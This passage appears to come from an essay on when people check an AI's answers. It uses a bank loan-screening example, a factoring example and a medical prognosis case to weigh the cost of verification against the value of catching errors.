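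People also have less reason to check a more accurate AI. If the second bank's network is wrong about only one application in 100, an officer who accepts its answer unchecked loses 0.01 × 30 = 0.3 minutes on average, so even a two-minute check would take more time than it saves. The applicant, who suffers most of the harm from a wrong refusal, may still want the check. The maze experiments suggest that the bank could get its officers to check more by rewarding them for the mistakes they catch, or by making the check much quicker.

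The findings about verification are the most likely to carry over to very capable systems, because people can often check an answer they could not have found. Someone who could not have found the factors of 8,051 can still multiply 83 by 97, and a lawyer can look up a cited judgment in minutes even if the AI found it among thousands. But a doctor who asks whether a patient will survive five years cannot check the answer that day, and a fluent argument for the answer may change only how willing the doctor is to accept it.
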